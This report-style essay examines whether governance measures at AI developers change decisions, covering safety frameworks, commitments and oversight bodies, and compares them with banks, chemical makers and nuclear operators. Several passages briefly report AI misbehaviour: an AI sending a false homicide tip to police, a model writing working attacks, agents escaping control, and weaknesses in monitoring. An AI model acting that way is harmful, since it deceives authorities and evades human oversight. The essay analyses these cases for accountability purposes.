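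Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, both signed the letter, so other employees took little risk by adding their names. The signatories also asked the government to act and demanded nothing of their own employers, which they described as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI is widespread inside these companies, but not whether staff can make managers do something they oppose. Google's staff did that in 2018, when they asked the company to drop a specific contract, Project Maven.

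### Do internal reports prevent harm?

The best evidence on internal channels comes from ordinary businesses. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses more than a million anonymised reports that employees of listed American companies made through systems run by NAVEX Global, a large hotline provider. The paper compares how many reports each company received with the lawsuits and government fines the company later faced, allowing for differences between companies.

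Stubben and Welch found that companies whose employees made more use of internal reporting systems had less legal trouble. Companies whose use was one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average company and a fairly heavy user, had 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years. If the average company faced 100 lawsuits and paid $50 million, the heavier user would face about 93 and pay about $40 million.

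This is a correlation. Companies whose managers listen may both receive more reports and treat people better, in which case the hotline itself would explain only part of the result. Still, the finding is a good reason for a board not to treat a lack of complaints as a sign that all is well.

More reporting by employees would probably reduce legal claims over some present harms from AI, such as discrimination or a chatbot's bad advice. Complaints about these harms arrive often, managers can usually fix the cause at moderate cost, and victims who get no remedy may sue. A developer could check after a few years whether more reports had led to fewer claims.

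Catastrophic risks have none of these features. If a disaster had a 1 percent chance each year, a company would expect to wait a century for one, so a record of no disasters would be almost no evidence of whether its hotline works. Acting on a report is also far more expensive. A company that dismisses a harassing supervisor loses one employee, but one that delays a new model by 90 days in response to a warning might lose $900 million in revenue. And the most important warnings may concern dangers that everybody in the company already knows about, as Hubinger's reply to Coxon suggests.

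A developer can at least test whether employees' warnings reach its directors. It could ask a few employees to report a serious but invented danger, without telling the managers in between, and count the days until a director responds.

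## What AI companies have done under these measures

Passing that test would show that a warning can reach a company's directors, but not that they would act on it. Most of the evidence about AI companies has the same gap. Researchers have closely read what the companies publish but have seen far less of how they make decisions.

### What would count as evidence

Take a developer that promises to test every new model for help with biological weapons. There are four things an outsider might want to know about that promise:

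- **Having a policy:** has the company published the promise?
- **Following it:** did staff test every model, and on time?
- **Acting differently because of it:** did the company delay a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead?
- **Reducing harm:** did fewer people get hurt as a result?

Anyone can read a policy, but checking whether staff followed it usually requires access to internal records. Showing that the policy changed a decision also requires working out what the company would have done without it. The policy's effect on harm is hardest to establish. A company can count how often its chatbot responds badly to suicidal users before and after a new rule, but it has no comparable count for a catastrophe that has never happened.

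A delay proves little by itself, because companies also delay products over bugs or chip shortages. The most convincing evidence would be a recorded disagreement in which managers wanted to launch a model, a committee or trust refused, and the company did not release it. No frontier developer has disclosed such a case.

### Why comparing companies misleads

Founders who worry about AI may set up a strict governance structure and also make cautious decisions. Their companies will then look safer than others even if the structure has no effect.

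Suppose ten developers have cautious founders and ten do not, and each builds the same number of risky models. The cautious founders delay 60 percent of these models and the others delay 20 percent, whether or not they have a trust. Eight of the cautious founders set up a trust, but only two of the others do. Companies with a trust then delay 52 percent of their risky models, and companies without one delay 28 percent. Having a trust seems to nearly double the number of delays, even though it has no effect in this example.

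Comparing companies can also make a useful rule look harmful, if companies adopt strict rules after a scandal or because their models are unusually dangerous. It is better to follow one company before and after a change, or to study a measure that outsiders imposed, because the founders' own caution explains less of the result.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in 2024. These included having testers attack their models, protecting unreleased models from theft, and doing more about bias, privacy and children's safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently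 scored every company and agreed on about three-quarters of the answers. The whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 77, while Apple came last with 13. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was about 17 percent. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent, which its own company scores rule out.)

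One question, on whether a company empowers its trust and safety team (the staff who deal with misuse and harmful content), came close to testing internal governance. Only Google and Inflection earned the point, for building the team's checks into the pre-launch process and letting it use a full range of tools against malicious users. OpenAI had a high total score but did not earn this point.

The study measures disclosure, so a company that protected its models well without saying so would score zero, and one that published a good policy could score full marks without following it. The average score for watermarking and similar labels was 92 percent, partly because companies that make no images or audio passed automatically. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual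 exploitation.

The scores may also reflect the selection problem. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 percent, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45 percent. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. They recommend that companies report, six months after making a promise, what they did to keep it and whether they would have done it anyway. Companies have an interest in the answer, but their reports would at least address whether the promise changed what they did.

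### Promises made in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The number of signatories later rose to 20.

The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, tracked the original 16 signatories. When the deadline passed, six had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Others published their frameworks late. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories with frameworks, six with nothing, and IBM and Samsung with documents of a different kind. *Frontier Safety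 Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also reports that eight of the 20 signatories, including all three from China, did not publish what they promised. Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

The deadline companies agreed to at the Seoul summit probably led some of them to publish frameworks. Meta and Microsoft published theirs in the month of the deadline, though Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs before the summit.

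These counts cannot show whether a company would keep the more demanding promise, to hold back a model whose risks it could not control. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do, an exception the Seoul promise did not contain.

### Promises that change without notice

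Outsiders can't check whether a company keeps a promise if they don't notice that the promise has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu then checked whether readers would learn about each significant change from the company's own account of the revision.

On a strict count, readers of the accounts would have missed 64 percent of the changes. The accounts covered about half of those with a general remark that did not say what had changed, and did not mention the rest. Google DeepMind, for example, removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for AI that accelerates research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

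When companies significantly changed an existing commitment, 75 percent of the time they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. They also added many new commitments, so weakenings made up just under half of all the changes. Companies left 70 percent of the weakenings partly or wholly unexplained, compared with 52 percent of the changes that made a commitment stronger.

Zhu does not claim that anyone hid these changes deliberately. Language models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Vague mentions were especially hard to distinguish from clear ones. Still, an auditor who reads only the current version of a framework will treat every unannounced weakening as the company's normal standard.

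### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses more kinds of evidence than the other studies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators, public documents and survey answers from five of the companies. Three of the areas are most relevant here.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Current harms | Existential safety |
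|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | F | C− | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Only one of the governance grade's four indicators concerns company structure, and the other three concern whistleblowing. The three leaders' written whistleblowing policies scored about the same (Anthropic 5.7 out of 10, Google 5.6 and OpenAI 5.4), so the difference between a B and a C− probably comes from their structures and track records. Reviewers thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had not lived up to their policies. No company earned any points for monitoring for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

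Companies with better governance grades mostly have better grades for current harms too, though Z.ai has a failing grade for governance and still has a better grade for harms than Meta. Reviewers who trust a company may also give it higher grades in every area, which would produce a similar pattern even if governance had no effect on harms.

The harms grade relies heavily on standard tests of how models behave, along with reported incidents, lawsuits and military use. It is not a count of people hurt, and the institute says the grade probably understates the harm. For existential safety, reviewers judged companies' plans and research because there is no outcome to grade.

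The institute also had to assume that companies' official statements were true. It campaigns on AI risk, and on some of its indicators it gives companies credit for agreement or cooperation, such as endorsing a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence or answering the institute's survey. Those two indicators fall under information sharing, a separate area, so they don't affect the grades in the table.

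### Three legal forms and one imposed agreement

In the AI Now Institute's report, Lévesque approaches the selection problem differently, comparing Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic over time as well as with each other. OpenAI is the most useful case because it has changed its legal form twice. If legal form mattered a great deal, its conduct should have changed too.

Lévesque concludes that all three companies resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". Comparing OpenAI before and after its legal form changed is useful because some of its leaders stayed. But its size, products and need for money also changed, so nobody can isolate the effect of the legal form. "Any" is also too strong, because Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in 2026 to keep its limits on how the military could use its models.

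The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set for OpenAI in 2025 are a better test, because outsiders imposed them. A year later, the *OpenAI Report Card* assessed how the company had done on them. The campaigners who published it were not neutral, because they had written to California's attorney general in May to complain that OpenAI's board lacked the safeguards for independent oversight.

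The campaigners judge that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for control by the nonprofit but not the intent. The Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the second director who is not also on the company's board, about six weeks before the agreement's deadline. The campaigners attribute the timing to public relations after the attack on Hugging Face. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

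Even so, this is one of the clearest effects any measure has had on a developer. The Foundation had gone more than ten months without making such an appointment, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Without the deadline, Christiano might well have joined both boards or neither. The agreement changed who sits on the board, but nobody has shown that it changed a decision about a model.

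The campaigners also list conflicts of interest. They report that Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo own shares in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement. D'Angelo has also served on the Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to halt a release.

The report card criticizes OpenAI for dropping the word "safety" from its mission statement and dissolving four safety teams in about two years, though what happened to the last one, the preparedness team, is disputed. It also questions whether the committee has the staff and money the agreement requires. Outsiders can't check this while the committee's work is confidential. The Federal Trade Commission may learn more, because in October it demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

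### Holding back powerful models

The most likely case of a safety framework changing a company's conduct is Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to switch on its protections against biological weapons. Its test results were ambiguous, and a company without a rule for such cases could have waited for clearer ones. Anthropic might have added filters anyway, since helping with a biological attack would ruin any business, but the rule plausibly made it act sooner.

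In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. Mythos could also write working attacks, in some cases for less than $50 per run. Anthropic did not offer the public a comparable model until June, when it released Fable 5, a version with more safeguards. The restriction cost Anthropic sales, but any company would have been reckless to sell a cheap tool for breaking into its own customers' systems. Anthropic probably would have made the same choice without a trust, and there is no public sign that the trustees or the board took part in the decision.

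Within days of Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Whether or not the order was wise, it stopped a model that Anthropic had released under its own procedures. No internal body at a frontier developer has publicly taken a similar step.

It is harder to tell whether these measures led OpenAI to pause training for two weeks in August 2026 and cancel the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The company's tests gave managers a reason to stop in both cases, but the attack on Hugging Face would have been reason enough for the pause, and most businesses would hesitate to sell a product that had failed their own tests. OpenAI has not said whether its safety committee asked for either decision.

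### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions cost more and was less obviously good for business. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it himself, and no trustee or director is known to have insisted on it. The company's leaders had chosen the restrictions, so they would probably have refused under any legal form that left them in charge.

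Anthropic's structure may still have protected the decision to refuse the Pentagon's terms. In an ordinary company, directors chosen by investors could have told Amodei to accept them. At Anthropic, investors had elected only one director, and the law let the board weigh the interests of people outside the company. Nobody on the board is known to have objected to the decision, so this protection was not tested.

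xAI is a revealing contrast. It gave up its status as a benefit corporation in 2024 and has since committed to supplying the military "without ideological constraints", as the Future of Life Institute notes. It would be easy to conclude that the legal form made the difference, but Elon Musk controlled both choices at xAI, just as Anthropic's founders made both choices there.

The refusal also gave Anthropic little insight into how the military was using its models. In June, an interviewer asked Amodei about a strike on an Iranian school that reportedly killed about 120 children. He said he did not know whether Anthropic's model had played a part, and that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the company's military work despite the limits Anthropic had set on it. They also noted that Anthropic,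 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

### Moonshot's training data

In October 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from a model's training data. This should make the model less useful to attackers, but it may also make it worse at helping customers defend their own software.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run a copy and remove its filters. Removing the material from the training data therefore makes more sense for a company that publishes weights, as Moonshot does, than for one that keeps its models on its own servers.

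It isn't publicly known who made the decision, and nothing connects it to a trust, a safety committee or an outside assessor. Moonshot is not on METR's list of companies that signed the Seoul commitments. It may have been responding to Chinese regulators, who require security assessments before a public release, or it may have feared foreign restrictions or been concerned about misuse. Because a company with no known governance body of this kind took a precaution that could make its product less capable, similar restraint at Anthropic or OpenAI is weak evidence that their special structures work.

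### Reports that came late or not at all

xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, though publishing one costs much less than delaying a model. Nobody outside xAI knows who made that decision. According to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, xAI's framework still didn't specify who has the authority to make it, and the company had no advisory, audit or oversight body. An internal auditor with a list of the promised documents would have noticed that the report was missing, but the chief executive could still have released the model without it.

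xAI's later record is no better. Zhu found no explanation for any of its four framework revisions, including one in June 2026 with 44 significant changes. California's SB 53 had by then begun to require large developers to give reasons for material changes, though Zhu does not accuse xAI of breaking the law. xAI also skipped the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time.

More careful companies have smaller gaps. OpenAI told the institute that outside testers finished testing one of its models only after staff had been using it widely. Their findings came too late to prevent any problems this internal use had already caused. Anthropic withdrew three earlier versions of a document on how it complies with the law, so readers can see the list of changes but cannot check that list against the old text.

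### Which measures have changed a decision

Informal pressure from staff has a better public record than most formal bodies. OpenAI's board removed its chief executive in November 2023, but he returned within days. The table omits effects visible only inside the companies.

| Measure | Public record so far | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Objections from staff | Changed decisions | Google left Project Maven; OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns |
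| Conditions set by attorneys general | Changed who sits on a board | OpenAI's Foundation added a director who is not on the company's board |
| Thresholds and tests in safety frameworks | Probably changed some decisions | Anthropic's protections against biological weapons; OpenAI's training pause |
| Internal ethics review | Influenced one release | DeepMind's committee and AlphaFold |
| Voluntary promises to governments | Mostly documents | Frameworks that appeared around the Seoul deadline |
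| Public-benefit charters | Mostly documents | No known release that a board delayed because of one |
| Embedded assessors | Findings, but no known effect on a release | METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring |
| Safety committee's power to halt a release | Never visibly used | OpenAI keeps the committee's proceedings confidential |
| Power of a trust or foundation to remove directors | Never visibly used | Both bodies have appointed directors, but neither is known to have removed one over safety |
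| Internal audit | Hardly tried | Little public evidence that any frontier developer has a full audit unit |
| Legal protection for staff under SB 53 | Untested | No known court ruling |

Several of the measures with no visible effect are less than two years old, so their short record is only weak evidence against them.

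## What other industries show

Banks, chemical makers and nuclear operators had risk officers, safety committees and shared codes of conduct long before AI developers did. Researchers have compared these measures with the losses, pollution and accidents that followed.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78 percent of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built an index of how much power each bank gave its risk staff. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and one of its five best-paid people, and if the officer's pay was close to the chief executive's. It also scored higher if the board's risk committee met often and included an independent director with finance experience.

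They compared this index with tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Tail risk averaged 4.7 percent. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had about 11 percent less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5 and 13 percent, depending on the method. A stronger risk function would thus go with a modest improvement, from an average fall of 4.7 percent on the worst days to one of 4.1 to 4.4 percent.

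Forty percent of the banks had a chief risk officer in 1994 and all of them had one by 2008, but the financial system still nearly collapsed. Appointing such an officer is therefore not enough to prevent a crisis. Over the whole period, the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of cases.

The main doubt is whether strong risk staff made banks safer or cautious banks hired strong risk staff. Ellul and Yerramilli got the 13 percent figure by following each bank over time, which removes the effect of any lasting difference in culture. But a bank that has had a scare may cut its risks and strengthen its risk staff at the same time. Their further tests suggested that such changes in caution could not explain the whole result, though they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate. Banks with strong risk staff also seemed to hold fewer of the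 mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled more fully for bank size.

They found that banks hit hardest by the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk staff more than other banks did in the following years. This is discouraging for anyone who expects companies to learn from a near miss.

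### Who the risk officer reports to

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked at 372 US banks between July 2007 and December 2008, when the average bank's shares lost 38 percent. For 85 of the larger banks, they could also study whom the risk officer reported to. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns than the others, while banks whose officer reported to the chief executive had significantly worse returns. Having a risk committee, or a risk officer among the top executives, made no significant difference to returns.

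This supports giving the second of the three lines direct access to the board, but only seven of the 85 banks had an officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. With so few banks, one unusual case can change the result. If six banks lost 10 percent and a seventh lost 80, the seventh would double the average loss from 10 to 20 percent. Aebi and colleagues measured governance before the crisis, so the losses can't have caused the reporting lines, but the researchers couldn't reliably rule out that some other difference between the banks explained the result.

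Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more independent boards, or with more directors who had worked in finance, did no better in the financial crisis and in some comparisons did worse. They suggest that boards may have pushed banks to take risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. Expertise and independence help reduce risk only if directors want to use them that way, so adding machine learning experts to an AI developer's board may not make the company more cautious.

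### Committees that the law required

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required US banks with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. This let researchers separate the effect of a committee from the caution of the people who choose to set one up. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found that banks that had created committees voluntarily had lower risk, especially if the members knew a lot about risk, but that risk did not fall at banks after the law forced them to create one.

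Most of the banks covered by the law already had a risk committee, as Stulz (2021) noted about an earlier version of the research in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*. The law forced only a minority to add one, and some of those may have gone without because the full board could do the work. This makes it less certain that caution, rather than the committee, made the voluntary banks safer, though that is the obvious reading. Stulz and colleagues also interviewed people about how these committees operate and concluded that the committees actively monitor managers, although tasks imposed by regulators get in the way.

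A bank can have the recommended risk oversight and still suffer large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out.

A law that required every frontier developer to have a safety committee could disappoint in the same way. Lawmakers would do better to specify the committee's powers, such as commissioning its own tests and stopping a release, and to ensure it has enough time to use them.

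### Paying executives for social goals

*Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation* (Flammer, Hong and Minor, 2019) studied S&P 500 companies from 2004 to 2013. The share that linked some executive pay to social or environmental goals rose from 12 to 37 percent over that period. After adopting such pay, companies reduced their emissions, produced more environmental patents and rose in market value compared with companies that had not adopted it.

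This result is more hopeful than Matteo Gatti's view that such pay schemes have generally achieved little. Again, the bonus may not be the cause, because a company that has already decided to pollute less may introduce it as part of the same plan. Cuts in emissions are also unusually easy to reward, since a factory can measure its emissions every year.

A developer could do something similar for present harms that it can count. It might base part of a product chief's bonus on how often the chatbot responds badly to users who mention suicide, provided that someone outside the product team does the counting. A bonus for avoiding catastrophes would be nearly useless, because an executive who halved the yearly chance of one from 2 to 1 percent would collect the bonus in 99 years out of 100 instead of 98.

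Making executives share in the losses may not help either. Aebi and colleagues cite a study of 95 US banks by Fahlenbrach and Stulz, which found that banks whose chief executives had stronger financial incentives did no better in the crisis. The chief executives had kept their shares and lost huge sums, so they apparently had not seen the crisis coming. Withholding an AI executive's shares until years after a launch would also discourage only the risks that the executive believes in.

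### Two industries that policed themselves

US chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members of the industry's main trade association had to commit to codes on pollution and safety. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with other companies using government records of toxic releases from several thousand facilities between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for each facility's size and industry. They found no evidence that members improved faster, and if anything members improved more slowly.

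The programme had no explicit penalties at that time, so a company could benefit from the reputation of membership without doing what it required. Members and non-members differed in other ways, which statistics can only partly correct for. The records also covered routine pollution, so the result does not show whether the programme prevented accidents.

In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, visit each plant, study how people work there and grade it. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* that they cared about these comparisons because they believed another serious accident at any plant could ruin the whole industry.

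The institute also had powerful outside support. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a reactor, and the operators' insurer requires membership in the institute. Events at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania, suggest how much that support mattered. The institute had criticised the plant for years with little success. In 1987 the regulator shut it down after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The institute then told the owner's directors that the company's leadership was at fault, and its top executives soon left.

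Rees relied on interviews and documents, and safety improved in the years he covered. But every US nuclear operator had joined the institute, so he could not compare members with non-members. The regulator had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the institute and how much from the regulator.

### The standards body AI companies are planning

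In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body to set safety standards, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

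The idea became public in July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. According to a Chinese financial news report, the companies first considered a partnership with the government (金融界, 2026, *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局*). That plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

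The companies plan to copy FINRA but without government oversight, the source of much of FINRA's power. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA. It can fine or expel them, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI body would set standards for tests before release, incident reports and the qualifications of outside auditors, but Stan notes that the companies have not said how it would enforce those standards.

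| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | Planned AI standards body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The chemical trade association's members | Every US nuclear operator | Undecided beyond the three founders |
| Who checks | Mainly the companies themselves | Visiting teams that include rivals' engineers | Qualified outside auditors, and possibly the body itself |
| Penalty for falling short | None set out | Pressure from other chief executives; trouble with the insurer | Not yet set out |
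| Government support | None for the codes themselves | A regulator that can close a plant | None planned |

As currently planned, the body would have better inspection than Responsible Care had, but its penalties may be just as weak. If the only penalty is expulsion, a developer may lose less by leaving the body than by delaying a profitable model. Expulsion would work as a penalty if large customers or insurers refused to deal with a developer that had failed its audit.

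Membership matters as much as the content of the rules. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to face the first round of assessments, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, another Chinese account of the plan. A developer outside the body could then launch a model while members wait. Critics also worry that the founders will write standards that make it harder for smaller rivals to compete. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an existing safety group that the three companies founded with Microsoft, doubted that another organisation would solve the problem.

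The choice of leaders could also create conflicts of interest. 李 reports that the working group has considered Paul Christiano and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as scientific advisers, though it had not approached everyone on its list. Christiano sits on OpenAI's safety committee, and METR assesses both OpenAI and Anthropic. Few people have the right skills, so some overlap may be unavoidable, but neither should help judge work that they or their organisation did.

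The companies had not settled on a single arrangement by 20 October. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's company were also working on versions of self-regulation, and that Trump had approved a basic framework for it. If several self-regulatory bodies emerge, a developer could join the most lenient one.

The government still intervenes at times. When Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police, the White House told AI companies that they must report security incidents and repair any harm, and called this "not optional". The Commerce Department intervened more strongly in June, when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5. But both actions were reactions to particular events. Unlike nuclear operators, AI developers do not yet know in advance what an inspector will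 look for or what could lead to a shutdown.

### How far the comparison goes

Banks and nuclear plants have known ways of failing, such as loan defaults and broken pumps, so inspectors can work from a checklist. AI developers have such lists for some present harms, but they are still discovering how agents escape control, and a new model may fail in ways its predecessor did not.

Older industries also have long records of losses, although these can mislead. Ellul and Yerramilli mention the argument that banks before 2008 judged their risks from history and so neglected events that looked very unlikely. An AI developer that judged the risk of a catastrophe from its record so far would make the same mistake, with much less history than the banks had.

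The bank studies measure losses to shareholders, who wanted to avoid them. A risk officer at an AI developer may have to prevent harm to strangers at shareholders' expense, which is harder to do with the same title and salary as a bank's risk officer. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in their own regions, so sharing a safety lesson did not help a competitor. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so sharing one could help a competitor.

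A regulator does not guarantee safety either, as the crashes behind the Boeing court decision showed. But the nuclear case suggests that managers pay more attention to inspectors who can call on a regulator.

| Finding | Present harms | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with powerful risk officers had smaller losses | Carries over, because staff can set limits from complaints and test results | Carries over in part; the officer can challenge managers but has no loss record to set limits from |
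| Banks did better when the risk officer reported to the board | Probably carries over, though the evidence comes from very few banks | Probably carries over, with the same weakness |
| Committees forced on banks did not reduce risk | Carries over as a warning | Carries over as a warning |
| Pay linked to environmental goals went with lower emissions | Carries over where someone independent can count the harm | Does not carry over |
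| A code without penalties did not speed up improvement | Carries over | Carries over, probably more strongly, because restraint costs more |
| Inspection by peers worked alongside a regulator and insurers | Carries over only with similar support | Carries over only with similar support and better tests |
| The size of each effect, and the gains in share price | Does not carry over | Does not carry over |

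The nuclear industry's practice of sharing near misses may be the easiest part to copy. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread what was happening. The plant was running at low power and avoided serious damage, but the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, who faced much the same fault eighteen months later. One purpose of the institute was to get such warnings to every plant. Even before they agree on penalties, AI developers could tell their rivals when an agent escapes control, how it got out and which safeguard failed.
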